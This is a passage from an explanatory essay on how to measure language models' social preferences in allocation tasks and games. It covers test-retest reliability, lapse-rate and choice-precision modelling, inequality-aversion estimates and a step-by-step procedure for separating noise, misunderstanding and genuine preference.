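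They also tested two older measures. The Ring Measure, which has 24 items, had a retest correlation of 0.599 and put 68% of people in the same category twice. The Triple-Dominance Measure, which gives only a category, did so for 70%. The comparison is slightly biased towards the Slider, because the two Ring sessions were two weeks apart. Later studies of the Slider with larger samples mostly found lower correlations, between roughly 0.7 and 0.8.

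These figures don't transfer to language models, partly because a retest correlation depends on how much the respondents differ, as the examples above show. Ten models may be much more or less alike than 46 people.

People and models also differ in their sources of error. A person may remember last week's answers, which raises the correlation, or be in a different mood, which lowers it. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of an earlier test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a questionnaire and describes this consistency as fundamentally different from human test-retest reliability. A model could therefore easily exceed 0.915 on the Slider without being a better subject than a person, because most of what makes people inconsistent is absent when a model is retested.

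The human retests also leave out much of what makes models inconsistent. The participants saw the same form twice, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if the instructions or the order of the options changed. Reversing the options changed the average angle of the models that Saponara and colleagues tested, which a retest correlation based on one order would have missed.

### Parallel instruments

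A parallel instrument measures the same preference with a different task. Murphy and colleagues compared two such instruments, the Slider and the Ring Measure, and found an average correlation of 0.649.

That is better than it sounds. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, measurement error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, so unreliable measures can't show strong agreement. The highest correlation to expect is

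maximum correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The human retest reliabilities of 0.599 and 0.915 limit the correlation between the Ring and the Slider to about 0.74, so the two measures agree nearly as well as their errors allow. A model score with a reliability of 0.67, as in the one-wording example, can correlate with another measure at no more than about 0.82, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable. Weak agreement between two allocation tasks could therefore come from using too few wordings in each.

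Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) designed a more demanding test of parallel instruments in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave 15 sets of choices to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The sets included Slider-type allocations, budgets to divide at different exchange rates, and the Equality Equivalence Test, which asks whether the chooser prefers an equal allocation to various unequal ones. Other sets measured concern for the environment.

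They then left out one instrument at a time, estimated each model's preferences from the rest, and used the estimates to predict its choices in the omitted one. A stricter version also removed from the remaining instruments any choice with the same payoffs as one in the omitted instrument. Without this step, a prediction could succeed merely because two instruments contain the same question, and the test would be closer to a paraphrase test.

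When Abels and colleagues fitted all the instruments together, all three models, given no persona, put about equal weight on their own payoff and the other party's. In strategic games, the same models put almost no weight on the other party's payoff.

Generous choices in one instrument and selfish choices in another could average out, so the equal weights don't show that the instruments agree. The predictions for the missing instruments are a better test of agreement. Three models are also too few for a useful reliability coefficient, because two unrelated instruments would rank them in the same order by chance one time in six.

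### Retesting after days or weeks

Few studies seem to have directly retested models' allocation choices. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested a related kind of choice, forcing eight models to choose between values such as security and universalism. It repeated some of the scenarios three to four weeks later and counted how often each model made the same choice.

The study interprets a low matching rate as random instability, but a model update during those weeks could also lower the rate. The rate also needs a baseline, because two independent replies from an unchanged model won't always match. If the model chooses one of two options 90% of the time, they match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Sampling each prompt twice on the same day would provide this baseline, and only a lower rate after the interval would suggest that the model had changed.

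A high matching rate on a retest also has limits, because it does not show whether a model would give the same answer to a paraphrased prompt. According to the same study, a model can be deterministic for a given prompt and still be sensitive to changes in the narrative.

Wu and Xiao's experiment comes closer to an allocation task. In each trial, the model made a single decision to give or keep. When the prompt contained no information about the partner, one model's giving rate rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although its name in the company's service stayed the same. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, even with 24 decisions per batch, the usual number in the study.

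The cause could be a change in the model or in the software around it. Wu and Xiao accessed three of their six engines through companies' command-line tools, and an update to such a tool might change the instructions it sends with the prompt.

The direction of some effects was more stable than the giving rate. A report that the partner had previously kept a donation reduced giving across versions and in five rewordings. A similar report about somebody else still had no detectable effect. But a strong response to information given as a percentage in one version was absent in another, so researchers can't assume that every effect will keep its direction.

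A score from a hosted model should come with the exact model name and the test date. Scores become outdated when a newer model replaces the one tested. For example, the repeated runs that Phelps and Russell did with GPT-3.5 in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest.

To detect changes, a researcher can repeat a small, fixed set of prompts throughout the study on both the hosted model and an open-weight model stored on their own computer. If only the hosted model's answers change, the company's service is probably the cause. If both models' answers change, the researcher should first check their own software.

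## Deciding whether variation shows noise, misunderstanding or preference

Suppose a model gives an average of $50 under one prompt and $20 under another, although both offer the same allocations. The two averages don't show why, but the replies across several tests are more informative because each of the four explanations tends to produce a different pattern. In the table, "gap" means the difference between the gifts under the two prompts.

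| Explanation | Repeating one prompt | Moving the options or changing the numbers | Asking for both payoffs | Printing both payoffs | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replies vary, but the average settles | No consistent effect | Correct answers | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| Response habit | Often the same reply | The reply keeps its position or number, so the allocation changes | Correct answers | Little effect | The habit remains |
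| Misunderstanding | The same reply or a mixture | The reply follows the misread payoffs | Wrong answers | The gap shrinks | The gap depends on how clear the wording is |
| Context-dependent preference | The same reply or a mixture | The allocation stays the same | Correct answers | The gap remains | The gap keeps its direction |

A context-dependent preference should also persist among models that pass a comprehension check. If the results for two wordings differ by 30 percentage points among models that misstate the payoffs but by only 2 points among models that state them correctly, misunderstanding probably causes most of the gap.

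The signatures overlap in several places. A model that misreads a prompt in a third of its runs produces varied replies with a stable average, just as noise does. A habit that depends on context can also look like a preference. For example, a model might answer "half" whenever a prompt mentions sharing and "nothing" whenever it mentions a market. The gap between these answers would survive paraphrasing, and the model could state the payoffs correctly, so the table alone would not distinguish the habit from a preference.

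### Utility, choice precision and lapses

A choice model separates what a chooser values from how reliably it acts on those values. Each option i has a utility U(i). The chooser usually favours options with higher utility, but on a fraction ε of trials it lapses and picks one of the n options at random:

P(i) = (1 − ε) × exp(κU(i)) / Σ exp(κU(k)) + ε/n

The sum runs over all n options. The part with the exponentials is the softmax, and κ is the choice precision. When κ is zero, the softmax gives every option the same probability. When κ is large, the chooser takes the best option almost every time. Abels and colleagues use this rule for one-shot choices.

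Low precision and lapses produce different errors. An imprecise chooser mostly makes small mistakes, such as giving $20 when it would prefer to give $10. When a chooser lapses, it is as likely to give $100 as $20.

Suppose a model prefers to give 10% of a pot, can choose any multiple of 10%, and lapses on 20% of trials. Its lapses average 50%, so its average gift is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Lapses make the model look almost twice as generous as it is. A model that prefers an equal split and lapses just as often still averages 50%.

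An average of 18% has many other possible causes. The table shows five respondents that all produce it.

| Respondent | Distribution of gifts |
|---|---|
| Prefers 10% and lapses on 20% of trials | 82% of gifts at 10%, the rest spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
| Prefers 10% but answers "50" out of habit on 20% of trials | 80% at 10%, 20% at 50% |
| Prefers 10% but swaps the amounts kept and given on 10% of trials | 90% at 10%, 10% at 90% |
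| Prefers to keep everything but chooses imprecisely (κ ≈ 4.2) | 35% at 0%, then steadily fewer, with under 1% at 100% |
| Prefers a little under 20% and makes no errors | 80% at 20%, 20% at 10% |

The averages are identical, but a plot of a few hundred replies would distinguish most of these respondents. Studies should therefore publish the distribution of gifts as well as the average.

Choices alone can't show whether a chooser cares strongly about the payoffs or chooses precisely, because doubling every utility and halving the precision parameter κ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale of the utilities before estimating κ. Abels and colleagues do this by making the absolute values of their main preference weights add up to 1.

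### How lapses can make capable models look selfish

If weaker models lapse more often, capability can appear to affect generosity even when every model has the same preference. With uniform lapses,

apparent gift = (1 − ε) × preferred gift + ε × 50%

The table applies this formula to five models with different lapse rates, for three preferences that the models might share.

| Lapse rate | Preferred gift 10% | Preferred gift 50% | Preferred gift 80% |
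|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 50% | 68% |
| 30% | 22% | 50% | 71% |
| 20% | 18% | 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% | 77% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

If all five models prefer to give 10%, lapses make the least reliable one appear to give 26%, while the most reliable one appears to give 10%. A researcher who plotted these averages against capability would find a perfect negative correlation and might conclude that capable models are more selfish. If all five preferred to give 80%, the same lapses would make the capable models look more generous.

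A researcher who knows the lapse rate can reverse the calculation:

preferred gift = (apparent gift − ε × 50%) / (1 − ε)

The result is sensitive to the lapse rate, ε. An apparent gift of 18% implies a preferred gift of about 14% if the lapse rate is 10%, 10% if it is 20%, and about 4% if it is 30%.

Items with a near-obvious answer can be used to estimate the lapse rate, which is how often a model chooses at random. In the second item of the Slider Measure, almost every chooser should pick (100, 50). A model choosing at random among the nine options would still pick it one time in nine, so if lapses cause all the errors, the lapse rate is 9/8 of the error rate. A model that misses the best option in 16% of trials would then have a lapse rate of 18%. Errors concentrated on the neighbouring option would suggest low precision instead. The estimate may be too low for harder tasks, where a model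 could lapse more often.

Lapses also complicate claims about the strength of models' preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These models may care more about which task they do, but fewer lapses would also make their preferences look stronger and more coherent.

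### The inequality-aversion estimates of Cook and colleagues

Cook and colleagues fitted a choice model to their dictator game. They based the utility on a theory of inequality aversion that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. If p is the share offered, the value of an offer is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the decider keeps. α measures how much the decider dislikes keeping more than half, and β measures how much it dislikes keeping less. Cook and colleagues add random noise scaled by λ, which gives the softmax above with κ equal to 1/λ and no lapses.

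When the offer is below half the pot, raising it by one percentage point costs the decider one point and narrows the gap between the players by two, so the decider gains from offering more only if α is greater than 0.5. If β is positive, the best offer is half the pot when α is above 0.5 and nothing when it is below. An offer of 30% is never the single best choice, so under this model such offers can only be noise.

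Cook and colleagues print their estimates as logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary numbers.

| Model | α | β | Noise λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
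| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 | – |

The human figures come from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022). Fehr and Schmidt used α and β the other way round from Cook and colleagues, who don't say whether they switched the human estimates to match. Either way, the average person's dislike of keeping more than half is below 0.5, while every model's except Maverick's is well above it.

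Cook and colleagues conclude that most of these models are more averse to inequality than people are. The estimates support only the weaker claim that the models more reliably offer about half, since a model that answers "about half" out of habit would also get a high α. Gemma 3 has no estimates because it offered nothing every time, and the parameters can't be estimated from replies that never vary.

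Cook and colleagues cite the pot-size result and the small noise as evidence that the models' preferences are consistent. A habit could also produce the pot-size result, and the noise is arguably not small. For Mistral Small 3.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.38 of the pot, while offering half instead of 40% raises the value by only 0.21. The fitted model would offer exactly half in only 46% of cases.

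The effect of perspective is a larger problem. Mistral Small 3.1's estimates imply an average offer of about 43%, close to the 44% it offered as Player A, but it offered only 16% when it divided the pot with the user. Noise can't explain this difference, because no value of λ brings the average below about 40% with these values of α and β. If λ and β stay the same, an average of 16% requires an α of about zero. The model therefore looks strongly averse to inequality as Player A but unconcerned about keeping more than half when it divides the pot with the user.

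The fitted preferences may be stable within a single prompt, but they are not a fixed trait of the model. The curve also has only one peak, while Cook and colleagues report that several models' offers cluster near both zero and half. A mixture of two responses would describe those models' offers better than a single preference with noise.

### Elicited preferences and choices in social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues provide the most thorough attempt to estimate preferences and decision errors together. They compared one-shot allocation choices by their Gemma, Muse and Qwen models with the same models' choices in strategic games. Their utility function is

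U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff] − q × |own payoff − other's payoff| + e × environmental outcome

Here m is the weight on money, q the dislike of inequality and e the weight on the environment. The altruism parameter a divides the weight on money between the two parties. A value of 0 means only the chooser's payoff counts, 0.5 means both payoffs count equally, and 1 means only the other party's payoff counts.

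The fifteen elicitation instruments contain 220 separate choices, 165 of which require a trade-off between the chooser and a passive recipient. Abels and colleagues weighted the choices by type of outcome, family of instruments and variant, so that an instrument with many items wouldn't dominate the estimate. They treated choices made in the same conversation as independent, which may make the estimates look more certain than they are.

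They also ran three social dilemmas, in which each player receives 10 tokens a round and picks a number from 0 to 10.

- In the Public Goods Game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but increases the players' combined earnings in most scenarios.
- In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
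- In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock, and taking too much lowers the returns and can destroy it.

The language models played each game with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. Each game lasted one to five rounds and had 500 scenarios. Each language model played 100 of these scenarios ten times to show how much its choices varied. The statistical model included precision and lapses for the one-shot choices. For the games, it also accounted for the possibility that a language model discounted later rounds, planned only one step ahead, or repeated its previous action.

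Without a persona, all three models had an altruism parameter of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks and close to 0 in every game. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings, which seems to conflict with the strong inequality aversion that Cook and colleagues found in other models. The difference may come from the task. In an ordinary dictator game, the total is constant, so a chooser with an altruism parameter of 0.5 and no weight on inequality is indifferent between all splits. Even a tiny dislike of inequality, or a habit of answering 50, would then produce equal splits.

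A model that chose at random would also get an estimate of a near 0.5, because Abels and colleagues used a prior that treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its interval would be wide, though, and its lapse rate high. Random choice is unlikely to explain the results for any of the three models, since their estimates moved close to 0 or 1 when they were instructed, through a persona, to value only their own payoff or only the other party's.

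Planning errors can't fully explain the gap between elicitation and games. Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there were no future rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the Public Goods Game.

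For example, suppose that in one round each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing all ten tokens leaves the contributor 4 tokens worse off and gives the partner 8. If we ignore the environment and inequality, a chooser with a = 0.5 would contribute everything, and one with a = 0 would contribute nothing.

Misunderstanding could still contribute to the gap, because the elicitation menus state the outcomes while the games require the model to calculate them from a rule. A model that mistakenly left the partner's share of the returns out of that calculation would look selfish even if it valued the partner's payoff.

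The persona results are evidence against this explanation. The average altruism estimate in the games was 0.93 when the persona valued only other people's payoffs and 0.05 when it valued only its own. The models could therefore work out which actions helped the partner, at least when a prompt told them to care. Printing both players' payoffs beside each possible contribution would test whether they also do this without such an instruction.

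The elicitation tasks may also encourage generous answers. Personas that cared only about material payoffs had an average weight on money of 0.98 in the games, close to the intended 1, but only 0.63 in the elicitation tasks. Menus with an option to support an environmental cause may prompt a charitable response even when the model is told to care only about money. Differences in reasoning effort could also contribute to the gap. The models used low reasoning effort for the elicitation tasks, and the study doesn't appear to specify the setting for the games.

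Abels and colleagues tested how well their model predicted choices in scenarios they had not used to fit it. With personas, the model predicted these choices better when it estimated both preferences and errors than when it fixed preferences at their intended values, and generally better than when it assumed nearly error-free choices. A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in another reasonably well. In most comparisons, it was at least as accurate as a benchmark that used the persona's intended preferences and assumed optimal play.

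These results suggest that the estimates capture something that carries over between games. They don't show that the fifteen instruments agree with one another, because Abels and colleagues don't report the results of their test on omitted instruments.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so the gap between elicitation and games could depend partly on those descriptions. They also caution that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. A low contribution could come from little concern for the partner, short-sighted planning or discounting future benefits. Different combinations of these can fit the same choices, so assumptions made before seeing the data influence which combination researchers infer.

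### Whether a changing answer can express a preference

Even if researchers rule out noise and misunderstanding, they may disagree about what remains. Some treat an answer that changes with the wording as evidence that there was no preference to measure. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes this position on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, arguing that a model is responding to surface form if relabelling or reordering the options flips its choice. Most of the 30 models tested were almost perfectly stable under new labels at some time horizons but less stable at others. Across eight framings, some models' choices moved by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

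Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make them indifferent to exchanging the two. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, so no single utility function could reproduce their answers. However, they were judging somebody else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own.

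Another view is that models have preferences over described situations, so they can answer differently in different situations without contradicting themselves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) supports this view with experiments in which models chose between pairs of options in various deployment contexts. Their choices changed systematically with the context, especially for subjective decisions such as those about harm or fairness between groups, while choices with a more objective answer stayed stable. A neutral context produced a distinct set of judgements, not an average of the others, so removing the context wouldn't reveal an underlying preference.

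This view explains why a model might share in a game and charge the full price in a market. But it can also account for any inconsistency, because a researcher can always describe two prompts as two situations. It is testable only if the researcher says in advance which features matter and predicts the choices under a new description. The evidence from dictator games is not encouraging. Dong and colleagues found that choices under some descriptions were a poor guide to choices under another.

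The changes could also reflect learned conventions, such as "split money equally" or "sell at the market price". A convention may produce the same answers as a preference in familiar cases. *General Social Agents* illustrates the problem with two instructions that could produce similar offers in a $20 dictator game. One is to offer a random amount between $6 and $9, and the other is to be self-interested but fair. Only a new setting can distinguish them, such as a game with a $5 pot, where the first instruction makes no sense.

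A rule to split equally is harder to detect because it works for a pot of any size. Changing how much the recipient gets for each unit given would expose it, as in the prompts where the recipient gets a quarter of the gift or four times the gift. A model that gives 80% in the first case and 20% in the second takes the payoffs into account, although it could still have learned its concern for equality as a convention. People learn such conventions too, so the origin of a rule is not a good reason to deny that it expresses a preference. Whether the rule responds to the payoffs matters more.

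By this standard, a single label effect doesn't rule out a preference. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position mainly matters when the model is close to indifferent. A position effect equivalent to $5 would hide a preference worth $2, but hardly one worth $40. A flip therefore doesn't disprove a preference when the model is nearly indifferent. It is much stronger evidence against one when a trivial change moves the gift from half the pot to nothing.

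### What internal activity can show

Zhang and colleagues used "generous" and "selfish" prompts to find features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave an average of 49.1% under the generous prompts and 22.1% under the selfish ones. To avoid features tied to one wording, they kept only those that consistently distinguished the two roles across eight more pairs of prompts, which varied the amounts, phrasing and adjectives.

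They combined the differences into a steering vector, similar to the control vectors of Cook and colleagues, and applied it while the model answered a neutral prompt. The vector also changed choices in other games. In the Trust Game, where an investor decides how much money to send to another player, the model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness.

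This is good evidence that the model reuses some internal machinery across social decisions, and it counts against the idea that each game triggers a separate memorised answer. But the vector comes from prompts that assign a role, so it may represent acting generously rather than the weight the model puts on other people's payoffs without an assigned role. If the model were instead following a general convention of fairness, it would also need an internal representation of that convention, which a researcher could steer too.

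Changing the price of giving also helps distinguish generosity from a preference for equal payoffs. When the recipient gets four times the gift, giving 20% makes payoffs equal, so a vector for equal payoffs should lower any gift above 20%, while a vector for generosity should raise it. Steering towards generosity increased giving in these games. This result fits a generosity vector better than an equality vector, unless the model was giving less than 20% before steering.

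*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Steering with an altruism vector raised the average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, again beyond an equal split. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker and more variable effects, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one internal scale. At high steering strengths, the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice. A large steering effect can therefore come from disrupting the model as well as from changing what it values.

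Neither study can settle whether a changed answer reflects a preference, because both show what researchers can make a model do. A more direct experiment would use two payoff-equivalent prompts that produce different gifts. The researcher would copy the generosity features from one prompt to the other, check whether the gap disappears, and then repeat the test with the features that track who receives which amount. Misunderstanding would become a less likely explanation if only the first change closed the gap, and a more likely one if only the second did. A learned convention could still involve the generosity features, so the researcher would also need to vary the price of giving.

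### A decision procedure

A researcher who gets different results from two payoff-equivalent prompts can test the possible explanations in roughly this order, from least to most demanding.

1. Repeat both prompts and plot the replies. If the difference between the averages is within sampling error, noise is a sufficient explanation. Clusters at 50% suggest a default answer, and clusters at complementary amounts, such as 10% and 90%, suggest swaps.
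2. Move the options, or change the starting amounts so that an equal split no longer corresponds to 50. If the model repeats the same position or number and the allocation changes, the cause is a response habit.
3. Ask for both payoffs in separate conversations, then repeat the choice with the payoffs printed. If the model often misstates the payoffs and the gap shrinks when it can see them, misunderstanding is the likely cause.
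4. Estimate the lapse rate under each prompt using items with a near-obvious answer. Equal lapse rates shrink a real gap, so a difference of 40 percentage points appears as 32 when the model lapses on 20% of trials. Unequal rates can create a gap where none exists.
5. Paraphrase each prompt several times without changing the situation. If the gap changes direction, the researcher can attribute it to particular wordings but not to the context.
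6. Predict how the gift will change with the price of giving, and then test the prediction in both contexts. If the gifts follow the payoffs as predicted and the gap remains, a context-dependent preference is the best explanation. If the model keeps giving a familiar share, a learned convention is more likely.
7. If more than one explanation survives, report all of them and state which test would separate them.

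The gap between Mistral Small 3.1's offers in its two player roles is far too large to be noise, but that settles only the first step. A habit of giving one fixed number can't explain the gap, because both prompts ask for a proportion and the answers differ, but the model could have a different habit for each prompt. The published results include no questions about the payoffs, so the cause could still be misunderstanding, a habit triggered by the wording, or a context-dependent preference. The easiest next test would be to ask the model who gets what under each prompt.
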